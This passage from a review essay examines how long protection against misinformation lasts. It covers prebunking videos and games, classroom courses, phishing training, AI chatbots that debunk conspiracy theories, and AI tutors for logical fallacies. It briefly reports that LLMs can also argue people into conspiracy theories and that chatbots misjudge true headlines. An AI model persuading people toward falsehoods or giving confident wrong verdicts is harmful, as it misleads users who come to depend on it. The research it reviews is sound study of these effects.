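Only the memory booster did much better than no booster. Its effect was larger than the 0.30 measured at the start, but the 0.30 comes from all 5,703 people who gave usable answers on the first day, while the later figure comes only from those who completed every stage.

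Almost half the participants in the text and game experiments had also dropped out by day 29. Dropout was similar across the groups within each experiment, so comparisons between groups are probably fair. But people who return for a third survey about manipulation may be more interested in the subject than most.

### Why remembering the lesson matters

Maertens and colleagues add memory to McGuire's idea that a sense of threat motivates people to defend their beliefs. In their memory-motivation model, motivation helps people learn the lesson, but how long the effect lasts depends mainly on how much of the lesson they remember.

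Someone who meets a manipulative post three weeks after a lesson has to notice that it resembles something in the lesson, recall what the lesson said and apply it. A person who has forgotten the lesson may still want to resist but won't know how. This could also explain why the text's effect lasted longer than the game's. The petition contradicted the fact that the text had taught, whereas Bad News players had to match unfamiliar posts to one of six techniques.

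The researchers quizzed participants on the lesson and asked how motivated they felt to resist misinformation. Across the experiments, quiz scores were the best predictor of resistance. Motivation mattered less, and in the game experiment it had no significant direct effect.

These correlations do not prove that memory causes the resistance. People who remember more of a video may simply be more attentive, which would help them on both tests. The boosters are better evidence because the researchers assigned them at random, but their results only partly fit the model. Repeating the video improved quiz scores by 0.33 and the memory booster by 0.27, yet people who saw the memory booster were much better at judging posts at day 29. The Bad News booster also improved memory without clearly improving judgement. One reason may be that the quiz tested the wrong kind of memory, such as which example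 the video had used. People can remember an example without being able to apply the lesson to a new post.

The threat booster is also weak evidence against motivation playing a role, because it did not make people feel more motivated (0.02). The experiment therefore could not show whether extra motivation would have prolonged the effect.

### When the test is part of the lesson

Without a booster, the video's effect lost significance within two weeks, but in the last experiment people who had no booster still showed an effect of 0.23 after 29 days. The effect probably lasted longer there because everyone rated ten posts straight after the video. The researchers meant this as a measurement, but it also gave people practice in using what they had just learned.

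Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, tested whether the protection from an inoculation video lasts longer if people are tested straight after watching it. In their first experiment, with 503 participants, one group judged social media posts straight after the video and again 48 hours later, while another judged posts only after 48 hours. At 48 hours, the group that had taken the immediate test was still better than a control group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones (d = 0.42), but the group that had not was no better than the control group (d = 0.01).

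A second experiment, with 673 participants, found much the same for a game. It also found that the immediate test strengthened people's memory of the lesson. Psychologists call this retrieval practice, in which recalling and using something makes it easier to recall later.

A study that tests everyone straight after the lesson measures the lasting effect of the lesson and the test together. That is a fair measure for a teacher who always ends with exercises, but it overstates the lasting effect of an advertisement, because someone who sees a prebunking video before a music clip takes no test afterwards. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing different people at each point in time, as Maertens and colleagues did in their text experiment, though this requires many more participants.

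This finding means that a 30-second video may protect people for only a few days if they don't practice. Practice is easy to add, and having people judge a few posts at the end of a lesson could extend the protection more than lengthening the video would.

### Two school programmes

If practice matters, schools should have an advantage, because teachers can return to a subject. Two recent trials in schools had very different results.

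In *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, Nygren and Efimova (2025) studied classes at a Swedish public school. Some classes played the game Bad News for about half an hour, while others attended a workshop of the same length on checking digital news. Teachers then led a discussion. Some classes also had lessons on misinformation in subjects such as history, psychology or art. About three months after the game and the workshop, neither had significantly improved how students rated true and false news. The subject lessons had no significant lasting effect either.

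The fact-checking workshop did not even get students into the habit of checking. At the follow-up, 13% of them said they had used a tool such as Google or reverse image search during the test, compared with 12% before the workshop. In the control group, 15% said they had.

This trial could easily have missed a small effect. The researchers planned for 1,000 students, which should have let them detect an effect of about 0.33, but they got complete data on only 459, with just 79 in the control group. Earlier classroom research had found an effect of about 0.3 for Bad News within days, and the trial would probably have missed an effect half that size after three months. The test for Bad News contained only three misleading tweets and one credible one. The researchers also could not fully control how the school assigned classes to the lessons. Because they did not test students straight after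 the lessons, they cannot tell whether an effect faded or never existed.

The trial in Bihar, India's poorest state, was much larger and tested a longer course. Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025), in *Countering Misinformation Early*, recruited about 13,500 students aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages. They randomly assigned villages to a course on misinformation or one on conversational English. Each course had four 90-minute sessions over about 14 weeks. A state agency offered both as official courses with a certificate, so students in both groups had a similar reason to attend.

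The misinformation course used health examples. Students learned about their own biases, practised judging sources and claims, and acted out talking to a parent who shares a false story at dinner. Each session began with a review of earlier material, and students had homework between sessions.

In the weeks after the course, students judged eight health stories, of which half were true and only two had come up in class. Those who had taken the course scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on an index of discernment than those who had learned English, and the result held when the researchers left out the two familiar stories. About four months after the course, the researchers interviewed 2,059 students again by phone. The advantage was still 0.26 standard deviations on health stories, and it was 0.31 on political stories from the 2024 election, which the course had never discussed.

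This study is the strongest evidence so far that teaching can have a lasting effect that transfers to a new topic. It assigned whole villages at random, waited months before measuring the effect, and included true stories. Its estimates cover everyone offered a place, although only about half the students attended all four sessions.

The figures are less conclusive on whether students gained discernment or became more suspicious. Straight after the course, they were slightly more sceptical of both true and false stories. Four months later, they believed false stories less (by 0.33 for health and 0.31 for politics), while their belief in true stories was not significantly lower. This suggests better discernment, but the health test has the same weakness as the first large test of Bad News. Almost everyone already believed its true stories, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, so even students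 who had become more suspicious might have accepted them.

The course also changed students' judgement more than their behaviour. Overall, students who took it were no more likely to choose a newspaper subscription over an entertainment magazine, or to volunteer to correct rumours in their community. Boys became more willing to do these things but girls did not, perhaps because local norms make it harder for girls to confront people in public.

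Students who had taken the course judged new stories better than other students did, even though they could not define the biases it had taught any better. This complicates the memory-motivation model, because practice may leave people with a skill that outlasts their memory of the terms. A quiz about the lesson would not measure that skill.

### Phishing training at a hospital

Most of these studies ask people to rate posts or headlines in a survey, whereas phishing exercises test what people do during an ordinary working day. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) analysed an eight-month trial among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, who received a fake phishing email about once a month. Employees who clicked the link saw phishing advice or an interactive exercise if they were in a training group, and an error message if they were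 in the control group.

Training made little difference. Averaged over the trial's ten emails, about 13.8% of people in the control group clicked, compared with 12.0% in the training groups. Which email people received mattered far more. Across all groups, fewer than 2% fell for a message about their Outlook password, but 31% fell for one about a change in holiday policy.

Most employees got very little of this training, although it was designed to be repeated and to give immediate feedback, which should have helped the protection last. Only those who clicked saw the training page, and about three quarters of all employees clicked no more than once in the eight months. More than half of the visits to the page ended within ten seconds, and employees completed the training in fewer than a quarter of visits.

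People who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing email. But they had chosen to complete it, and may have been more careful to begin with. People who completed more of the non-interactive pages were more likely to click later.

The hospital also required everyone to take a general security course once a year. Ho and colleagues found that employees who had taken it in the past month were no less likely to click than those who had taken it 11 months earlier. Either the course never changed how people handled email, or its effect wore off within weeks. Earlier studies they review found that people do better on security quizzes after such training, but lose the gain within four or five months, or even within one.

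The trial counted clicks on simulated phishing emails but, like many prebunking studies, did not measure how people treated genuine messages. Even the small improvement might therefore reflect more caution about all emails.

### An undiminished effect on Instagram

*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reported no decay after five months. In this field study, 375,597 British Instagram users aged 18 to 34 were shown a 19-second video about emotional manipulation, which used an invented headline linking yoga to cancer as its example. Between one and ten days later, 60% of the treatment group correctly identified the manipulation in a headline, compared with 38% of the control group. Five months later the figures were 66% and 44%, so the gap was still about 22 percentage points.

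It would be remarkable if a 19-second advertisement outlasted a 15-minute game by months. The way the researchers formed the groups offers another explanation.

Instagram's advertising system does not allow true random assignment, so the researchers grouped people by the birth months in their profiles. Users born in April, July or October formed the control group and did not see the video. This is a reasonable substitute, because people born in April are unlikely to be better at spotting manipulation than people born in May.

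But the researchers then kept only the treatment-group users who had watched at least half the video, about 12% of those it reached. The control group had no such filter, so it included people who would have scrolled past the video. The study therefore compares young people who were willing to watch an advertisement about manipulation with young people in general. If the first group was already more interested in the subject, it would have scored higher even without the video.

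If the groups had differed from the start, the gap between them would not depend on anyone remembering the video, so we would expect it to stay stable over five months, as it did. A lasting effect of the video could also produce a stable gap.

A fairer comparison would have tested everyone offered the video, as the Bihar trial did with its course. If the video raised scores by 21 points among the 12% who watched half of it and did nothing for the rest, the average gain would have been about 2.6 points. That figure would be more useful to an advertiser deciding whether to pay for a campaign.

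Instagram limited the test to a single question with two possible answers. Users had to decide whether a headline used fearmongering or a false dilemma, and the correct answer was fearmongering. As in the YouTube trial, there was no honest headline to identify people who saw manipulation everywhere. Users also didn't have to say whether they believed the headline or would share it. Only 38% of the control group answered correctly, well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the question misled many people. A video about emotional manipulation might have helped viewers choose the right label without making them any harder to manipulate.

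Fewer than 1% of the users in each group answered the first poll, and the later poll probably reached mostly different people. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge these problems, including the chance that more motivated users watched the video and answered at follow-up. The study, funded by Google's Jigsaw unit, shows that a campaign can reach many young people cheaply, but it is weak evidence that the protection lasts.

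### What makes a lesson last

Retrieval practice has the clearest experimental support. Capewell and colleagues found that people who took a test straight after the lesson did better than people who did not, whether the lesson was a video or a game. But the video result covers only two days, and nobody has shown how much practice people need to stay protected for a year.

Some forms of repetition help. The memory booster worked well, but showing the same video again added almost nothing, even though people then remembered it better. A reminder may need to focus on how to recognise the technique rather than repeat the whole lesson, including the warning. Maertens and colleagues suggest that forgetting may slow down after several boosters, as it does in other kinds of learning, but they gave people only one.

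Making a lesson memorable is not enough to make its protection last. In *Rhyme or reason*, Dobber, Strikovic and Tulin (2026) designed a memorable, easy-to-apply rule for judging information. It improved discernment more than traditional media literacy teaching did in the immediate test, but the advantage had gone by the second survey.

The evidence for more hours of teaching comes mainly from the Bihar course. Badrinathan's *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, an earlier field experiment with 1,224 people in India, tested an hour of face-to-face training during the 2019 election. The training did not improve people's ability to identify misinformation. The Bihar course did, and it was six times as long, but it also had younger participants, homework, specially recruited teachers and a different subject. Amar and colleagues found signs that students needed at least two sessions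 to benefit, and three for most outcomes. However, students chose how many sessions to attend, so the keener ones may have done better anyway. The Swedish psychology lessons took two and a half hours and had no detectable lasting effect.

The Bihar students took summary sheets home, and their parents also became better at judging health stories, by 0.27 standard deviations. Reminders at home, rather than memory, may therefore explain some of the lasting effect.

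All of this depends on people practising. The hospital could send its employees a new exercise every month, but it could not make them spend more than ten seconds on it. The organisers in Bihar offered a certificate, held classes with a teacher in the room and sent staff to remind families of the next class. They estimate the full cost at $4.84 per student, or less than a dollar if existing teachers gave the lessons and the materials already existed. An AI tutor could offer practice even more cheaply, but it would still have to get people to come back.

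## What happens to people's own judgement after an AI has corrected them?

Many experiments have found that a chatbot's answer can change people's minds about a rumour, sometimes for months. Far fewer have tested whether people then judge the next rumour any better on their own, and those studies found no lasting improvement.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Psychologists long doubted that evidence could change the minds of people who believe in conspiracy theories, because such beliefs seemed to meet a need for certainty, control or belonging. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that believers had never heard a good enough counterargument. Committed believers often know more about the theory than the friends who argue with them, and two people may believe the same theory for different reasons. An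 LLM can respond to the particular reasons each person gives.

In their experiments, participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. The LLM GPT-4 Turbo condensed this into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers analysed responses only from people who rated it at least 50. They gave the model each person's reasons and rating and told it to persuade them that the theory was wrong. After three exchanges, which took 8.4 minutes on average, participants rated the same sentence again. A control group talked to the model about firefighters, American medical care, or whether cats are better than dogs.

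Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27% of the people who had discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers contacted participants again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change since the end of the conversation. The effect was still clear when they assumed that everyone who failed to return had gone back to their original belief.

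In 2026 the journal *Science* warned readers, in Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, that the paper's published analysis had not applied the screening criteria consistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. That September, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data with 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190 in the original paper. The corrected abstract still reports a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months.

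Other experiments support the finding. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, extended the results to antisemitic conspiracy theories, which are among the oldest. The method also seems to work on new ones. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes a test on 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that chatbots can counter such theories before they become entrenched.

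### Why the conversations work

Several features of these conversations might explain their effect. The chatbot is polite and patient, writes at length, supplies facts and may seem neutral. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed these features one at a time in an experiment with 1,290 believers.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
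|---|---|
| Standard version | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Researchers told people that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence did clearly worse. In that version, the AI still said it disagreed but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. For example, it asked people who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think about the victims and first responders.

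A second experiment, with the newer model GPT-5.2, tested whether changing people's beliefs requires a conversation. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation and by 11.8 after a single message tailored to the person's reasons. It fell by only 1.4 points after a chat about something else.

Each comparison in the table had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least six or seven points, which is more than half the standard effect. Rapport or length might therefore still have a smaller effect. Trust in AI seems to help, although people with little trust in it also changed their minds. People evidently don't need to believe they are talking to an AI, because *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found similar effects when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

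These results make the conversations look more like honest persuasion than manipulation. The AI can announce its aim in advance without losing much of its effect, and it persuades mainly by giving reasons that people can weigh. But the AI chooses the evidence, and few people will check it. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the 2024 conversations as true. A model with other instructions could be far less reliable. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that LLMs can also argue people into conspiracy theories.

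### A changed belief is not a skill

One popular argument that the moon landings were fake is that the American flag appears to wave where there is no wind. In one of the conversations, the AI explained that a horizontal rod along the top edge held the flag out. Someone who learns this can answer that argument, and may remember the answer for years, but they have not learned how to check a different photograph that someone sends to their family chat.

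The two-month result therefore passes the test that Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff propose for boosts, because the effect lasted after the AI was gone. But a boost is supposed to improve a competence, and the follow-up measured the belief that the AI had already discussed. It also didn't expose people to a new argument for the theory, so it cannot show how well they would resist someone who tried to win them back.

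One result from the 2024 experiments suggests a wider effect. Participants in the first experiment also rated 15 other conspiracy theories. Average belief in these fell by 3.1 points among people who had discussed their own theory with the AI and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. Some of the fall remained two months later.

This spillover is much smaller than the effect on the theory that people discussed, and it is ambiguous in the same way as the early results on prebunking. All 15 theories are false, so people may just have become more suspicious. PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* gives another reason not to expect much spillover. It describes a meta-analysis by Stasielowicz, who found larger effects when the arguments addressed the beliefs the researchers later measured.

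### Four weeks of judging news with an AI

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) at the MIT Media Lab tested whether conversations with an AI improve people's own judgement of new items. Participants judged whether news items, each an image with a headline, were real or AI-generated fakes. The chatbot, which used GPT-4o, searched the web for the headline and checked the image for signs of manipulation. The researchers adapted its instructions from the conspiracy experiments, so its job was to persuade people of the right answer, not to teach them.

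Participants took part in sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4. Each session had three stages:

- Before AI: they judged four items alone, two real and two fake.
- With AI: they discussed the same four items with the chatbot, for up to nine exchanges each, and judged them again.
- After AI: they judged four new items alone.

The researchers recruited 105 people in the US and the UK. Of these, 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, which left 67 for the analysis.

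People's accuracy was on average 21 percentage points higher with the chatbot than before they used it. People who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and those who started with the right one almost always kept it.

The gain did not carry over to new items. In the stage straight after AI use, accuracy was 15.3 points lower at week 4 than at week 0, or about 0.6 fewer correct answers out of the four items each person judged. Accuracy on fake items dropped by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed.

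This pattern is the opposite of the suspicion that some prebunking lessons cause. Participants accepted more fakes but were no better at accepting real items, so they had become worse at telling the two apart, not just more trusting. Rani and colleagues suggest that people who had learned to rely on the AI for verification became less vigilant on their own.

Accuracy before AI use is the better measure of a lasting skill, because at weeks 2 and 4 people had not used the chatbot for two weeks. This accuracy was 6.8 points lower at week 4 than at week 0, but the fall was not statistically significant (95% interval from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7). By then people had discussed eight news items with the chatbot. The experiment therefore gives no sign that these conversations taught them to judge such items alone, and any improvement it missed was probably small.

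Many participants nevertheless thought they were learning. The researchers classed 18 of the 67 as people who began sceptical of the AI but later said it had taught them something. Others noticed that they had done little of the work. One participant wrote in the first session that the chatbot's tips were helping, but by week 4 said that the chatbot had checked the sources and left the participant "fairly passive". The groups are loosely defined, since Rani and colleagues use this participant as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

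### Did the AI cause the fall?

The experiment had no group that judged the same kind of news for four weeks without using the AI. This is its most serious weakness, and Rani and colleagues acknowledge it. They cannot separate the chatbot's effect from anything else that changed between the first and last sessions. For instance, the fakes that people happened to see at week 4 may have been harder to spot, or people may have lost interest in the task.

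The researchers acknowledge that fatigue is another possible cause. Each session lasted about 40 minutes, and the new items came at the end. Tiredness would have lowered scores in the first session too, so it cannot by itself explain a fall over four weeks. But people may have tired sooner or made less effort by the third session, and carelessness might lower scores more on fakes if people tend to call an item real unless they look closely.

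Each person judged only two new fakes at the end of each session, so the estimates are noisy. The fall was statistically significant, but the experiment gives weak evidence that it was larger after AI use than before it, because the interval for the earlier stage also includes a loss of 15.3 points. The paper mainly compares a significant fall with a non-significant one, and two such results can easily come from the same underlying change.

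The choice of items also favoured the chatbot. The researchers began with 55 and removed the six it misjudged, so participants discussed only items that it had classified correctly in testing. In everyday use the chatbot would sometimes be wrong, which would reduce the 21-point gain. Its mistakes might also give people a reason to stay alert, so the effect on their unassisted judgement could also differ.

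Even if the AI did cause the fall, the loss may be brief. Rani and colleagues point out that accuracy partly recovered between sessions. People who have just let a chatbot do the checking may put less effort into the next few items and then return to normal, which would be a temporary lapse rather than deskilling. The experiment does not establish a lasting loss, although the abstract suggests that AI may "ultimately degrade" people's abilities. The results give much better support to the narrower claim in the paper's title, that the dialogues build no lasting skill.

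### Guiding questions and better judgement

The chatbot explained more in some conversations and asked more questions in others. Rani and colleagues had an LLM label each conversation for 21 strategies, such as checking sources, looking for flaws in the image or asking guiding questions. They then compared these labels with accuracy on fake items.

Guiding questions had the strongest positive correlation with accuracy before AI use (r = 0.46, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). They also correlated with higher accuracy on new items straight afterwards (0.29), but with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation (−0.18, not significant). Accuracy before AI use tended to be lower when the chatbot gave away the answer at the start (−0.31).

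These results don't establish that people learn from a chatbot's questions but not from its answers, because the strategies weren't assigned at random. The chatbot knew each person's first answer before it chose what to say, and it had instructions to reinforce a right answer and argue against a wrong one. People who were already good at spotting fakes would therefore have had different conversations from people who were often wrong, perhaps with more room for questions. In that case, the chatbot would have asked them more questions because their judgement was already good.

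Some of the correlations could also be due to chance. With 21 strategies and three measures of accuracy, there were up to 63 to examine, and about three would look significant even if none of the strategies mattered. The link with accuracy before AI use is strong enough to deserve a proper test, but the link with accuracy afterwards (p = 0.047) could easily be a coincidence. To find out whether guiding questions help, researchers would have to assign some people to a chatbot that asks such questions and others to one that does not.

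### A larger study with a control group

Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, included a control group, which the MIT experiment lacked. They tested about 2,200 people in the US, India and Singapore on real photographs with false captions. One showed Singapore's president with Volodymyr Zelensky, but the caption said he was meeting the prime minister of New Zealand.

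The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group got links to sources, another got a written explanation, and a third used a chatbot that asked questions about the image, the caption and the source before it gave its verdict. The control group saw unrelated news and got no fact-checking. A week later, the researchers tested 2,142 people again, at first without any help.

Immediately after the conversation, people who had used the chatbot judged items slightly more accurately than the control group (d = 0.10). The links and the written explanation had no significant effect on accuracy, but all three kinds of help made people a little less willing to share false claims. After a week, none of the three groups judged items reliably better than the control group.

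Jaidka and colleagues go further and argue that the chatbot left people worse off. Between the two tests, the chatbot group's score fell by 0.10 points more than the control group's on a five-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The chatbot group's scores on the first test also already included the chatbot's benefit, which the researchers put at about 0.07 points. Most of the extra fall could therefore be the loss of that gain, which would leave people roughly where they would have been without the chatbot.

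The results for single countries look more worrying but are hard to interpret. In India, the chatbot group did significantly worse when the researchers used people's last false item as the starting point. In Singapore, it did worse only on items that people had seen before. In the US, there was no consistent effect. The researchers ran many such comparisons and found no statistical evidence that the chatbot's effect differed between countries.

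The study cannot show whether repeated use wears down people's judgement, because participants used the chatbot in only one session before the test a week later. The MIT experiment might have failed to find learning because it was small, or because its chatbot argued when it should have asked questions. This study makes both explanations less likely, because it had a much larger sample and a chatbot that asked questions before giving its verdict, and participants still had no measurable advantage a week later.

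Jaidka and colleagues also cite an experiment with 894 people in the US and India, in which some received political information from a chatbot and others read the same content as a list. The chatbot users felt more confident and thought they had learned more than the list readers did, but they were worse at telling true claims from false ones. If that result holds up, conversation can make people feel better informed without improving their judgement.

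### When the AI is wrong or unsure

People who learn nothing from a reliable AI depend on its verdicts. They may not mind, but they most need their own judgement when a verdict is wrong.

An early study, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023), found that AI fact-checks can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Its 2,159 American participants saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some also saw fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5, which correctly identified 90% of the false headlines but confirmed only three of the 20 true ones. It called four of the true headlines false and was unsure about the rest, often because it had no information about recent events.

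ChatGPT's fact-checks did not improve people's discernment, whereas fact-checks written by humans improved it by 18 percentage points. When ChatGPT wrongly labelled a true headline false, the share of people who believed the headline fell by about 13 points. When ChatGPT gave an uncertain verdict on a false headline, the share who believed it rose by about 9 points. Some people may have thought a headline was more likely to be true because ChatGPT did not reject it.

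ChatGPT 3.5 is several generations old, and newer systems can search the web. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports experiments in which 705 Americans used live chatbots based on GPT-5.1. There were two chatbots, one using left-leaning news outlets and the other right-leaning ones. Both had to cite their sources and consult a fact-checking site such as Snopes where possible. In the first experiment everyone used both chatbots, and in the second people chose one. The chatbots gave the right verdict on 80% to 91% of headlines, depending on the chatbot, the experiment and whether the headlines were true.

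Participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after they used the chatbot. The table lists the average change for the first experiment, then for the second.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong | AI called the headline unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| True headlines | +0.93, +1.09 | −0.96, −1.02 | −0.63, +0.19 |
| False headlines | −0.78, −0.85 | +0.45, +0.27 | −0.49, −0.66 |

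Correct verdicts helped people tell true headlines from false ones, and the chatbot's politics made little difference. He et al. probably got better results than DeVerna et al. because their chatbots were right far more often. He et al. had set up their chatbots specifically for fact-checking, and a general chatbot might make more mistakes. Their experiments also had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change in ratings may reflect what people thought the researchers expected.

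The middle column is the most relevant to people's own judgement. When the AI wrongly rejected a true headline, people's trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when the AI was right, and they showed no sign of noticing the mistake. They were harder to mislead about false headlines, where a wrong verdict moved them 58% as far as a right one in the first experiment and 32% as far in the second. The AI may have made its mistakes on unusual headlines, which would make the comparison uneven. Still, people seem to have kept some of their own doubts about false headlines, but little ability to stand by true ones when the AI rejected them.

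"Unverifiable" verdicts made false headlines more believable in the older study, but in the newer one they lowered trust in false headlines and had mixed effects on true ones. People may take the label as a warning when the system has just searched the web, but take an older chatbot's statement that it lacks information as a gap in its knowledge. No experiment has directly compared the two kinds of response.

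Everyday chatbots still make such mistakes. In August 2026 the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) reported that several gave it misinformation when it asked about fake content and false claims circulating online. Some of these answers came after Full Fact had published its own article on the claim, so a quick search could have led a user to the correction.

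## Can an AI tutor teach the skill instead of supplying the verdict?

A chatbot that corrects a false belief usually does the judging for the user. A tutor would instead ask what the evidence is, point to a gap and let the user decide, in the hope that practice with help teaches the user to judge alone. Researchers have built such tutors, but there is little evidence that users keep the skill. In one trial, people who had practised with an AI playing a scammer or a victim did better immediately afterwards than people who had only read about scams. About a month later, they were no longer reliably ahead.

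### Questions instead of explanations

A Socratic tutor questions the learner and challenges their reasons before giving the answer, or instead of giving it. The learner still gets the practice that Fan warns an assistant may take away.

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, approach the problem through incidental learning, which means learning something while trying to do something else. A shopper who asks an AI which of two cereals is healthier is trying to choose a cereal, not to learn about nutrition. If the AI names one and gives its reasons, she can follow the recommendation and ignore the reasons. If it gives only the reasons, she has to use them to choose, and she might remember them on her next visit.

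*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) compared questions with explanations. Its 210 participants judged whether statements were logically valid. Some got an AI's verdict with an explanation, some got a question the AI had made from its explanation, and some got no feedback. For a statement such as "flu jabs cause colds, because a man caught a cold after having one", the explanation might be that a single case doesn't establish a cause, and the question might be whether one man's cold is enough to show that the jab caused it.

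The group that got questions was more accurate than either of the other groups at judging logically flawed statements. Its members were also more eager to check information against further sources.

Participants had the question in front of them while they judged, so this was assisted performance. The AI had already found the weak point and asked about it. Someone who can say whether one case shows a cause may still not think to ask that unprompted. The reported gain was also for flawed statements, and a pointed question could make people doubt a sound argument too.

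Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* presents the technique to designers as a way to reduce overreliance on AI. It warns that such measures can backfire and tells designers to test them with their own users.

### A tutor for bad arguments

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built LFTutor at ETH Zurich to teach people to recognise logical fallacies, which are arguments that persuade although their reasons don't support their conclusions. The tutor, described in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, carries on a whole debate instead of only asking a question about one statement.

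Suppose a voter thinks that a candidate is unfit for office because a friend of his was involved in scandals. LFTutor analyses such arguments with a model from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, which divides them into three parts:

- The claim is the conclusion, in this case that the candidate is unfit.
- The grounds are the evidence for it, in this case the friend's scandals.
- The warrant is the assumption that connects the two, in this case that a friend's scandals show the candidate's own incompetence.

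The fault lies in the warrant, the assumption that connects the evidence to the conclusion. People often leave the warrant unsaid, which makes it easy to overlook. A fact-checker would be little help, because the scandals may be real.

LFTutor gives the learner a fallacious text to defend and argues against it. It deals with each reply in four steps.

1. It checks for repetition. The system keeps a list of the points on which it and the learner disagree. If the learner repeats an old claim with the same examples or assumptions, LFTutor asks for a new argument and skips the next two steps.
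2. It looks for what the reply lacks. The learner may be asking for an explanation, may have given no evidence, or may have left out the assumption that links the evidence to the claim. The argument may also be complete but clearly flawed.
3. It picks one move. It can explain the flaw, ask for evidence, challenge an assumption or refute the argument. If several moves would fit, it picks the one that comes first in this order, so it refutes an argument only once the learner has built a complete one.
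4. It checks its own draft. Another LLM call examines whether the draft makes the chosen move and stays on the subject. If it doesn't, LFTutor writes a new one.

Shi and colleagues illustrate the task with the scandal example. In a lesson on it, the voter might first reply that the two men are close, so the friend must have influenced the candidate. LFTutor would add this to its list of disagreements. The reply contains a claim and an assumption but no evidence, so the tutor would ask for an occasion when the friend's actions harmed the candidate's performance.

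The voter recalls that news reports once described the candidate as fit for office, but that the candidate's own problems came to light after his friend's scandals. This is new evidence, so LFTutor can't object that the voter is repeating the same claim. But the voter has not explained why the friend should be responsible for those problems, so the tutor asks why one thing must have caused the other just because it came first.

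If the voter answers that bad behaviour always spreads between friends, the argument is complete but flawed, and the tutor refutes it, perhaps by pointing out that reporters look harder at anyone close to a scandal and so may have found problems that were there all along.

By now the voter may have found a better argument. If the candidate's own problems are serious, they are a reason to doubt him, whoever his friends are. If a chatbot had only called the first argument a fallacy, it would have been right, but the voter might never have noticed the difference between evidence about the friend and evidence about the candidate.

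### Faults in ordinary chatbots

Before building LFTutor, Shi and colleagues looked for weaknesses in how an ordinary LLM teaches. They had GPT-4o simulate discussions between a teacher and a student who believed a fallacious statement. In 53% of the dialogues, the teacher never explicitly challenged the student. In 90%, its only strategy was to suggest considering the broader context and balanced perspectives. It often repeated what the student had said without adding anything (60%), or named a fallacy, such as "ad hominem", without explaining the term (43%).

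These figures come from an older model playing both parts, so they may not describe how current assistants teach people. But software designed to be agreeable could plausibly have the same faults. Advice to consider the broader context is hard to disagree with, and it gives the voter no reason to examine the link between the friend and the candidate.

Shi and colleagues then compared three tutors, all based on GPT-4o. The first had instructions to convince the student that the text was fallacious, the second had the same instructions plus a list of faults to avoid, and the third was LFTutor. Each tutor held 1,000 dialogues with simulated students, and another LLM judged whether it had avoided each of eight faults. For five of those faults, the table gives the percentage of dialogues in which each tutor avoided the fault.

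| Fault | Ordinary tutor | Tutor with a list of faults | LFTutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up its position | 8.7 | 48.1 | 87.9 |
| Not challenging the student | 54.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| Not asking for evidence | 11.1 | 95.7 | 96.1 |
| Sticking to one strategy | 43.4 | 63.0 | 91.2 |
| Following the student instead of guiding | 4.4 | 41.5 | 43.6 |

A list of faults was enough to make GPT-4o challenge students and ask for evidence. LFTutor's extra steps mattered more for whether the tutor held its position and varied its approach. In a smaller test without LFTutor's check on its own drafts, the share of dialogues in which it asked for evidence properly fell to 55%. Even the full system guided the discussion well in fewer than half of its dialogues.

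### Good teaching is not yet learning

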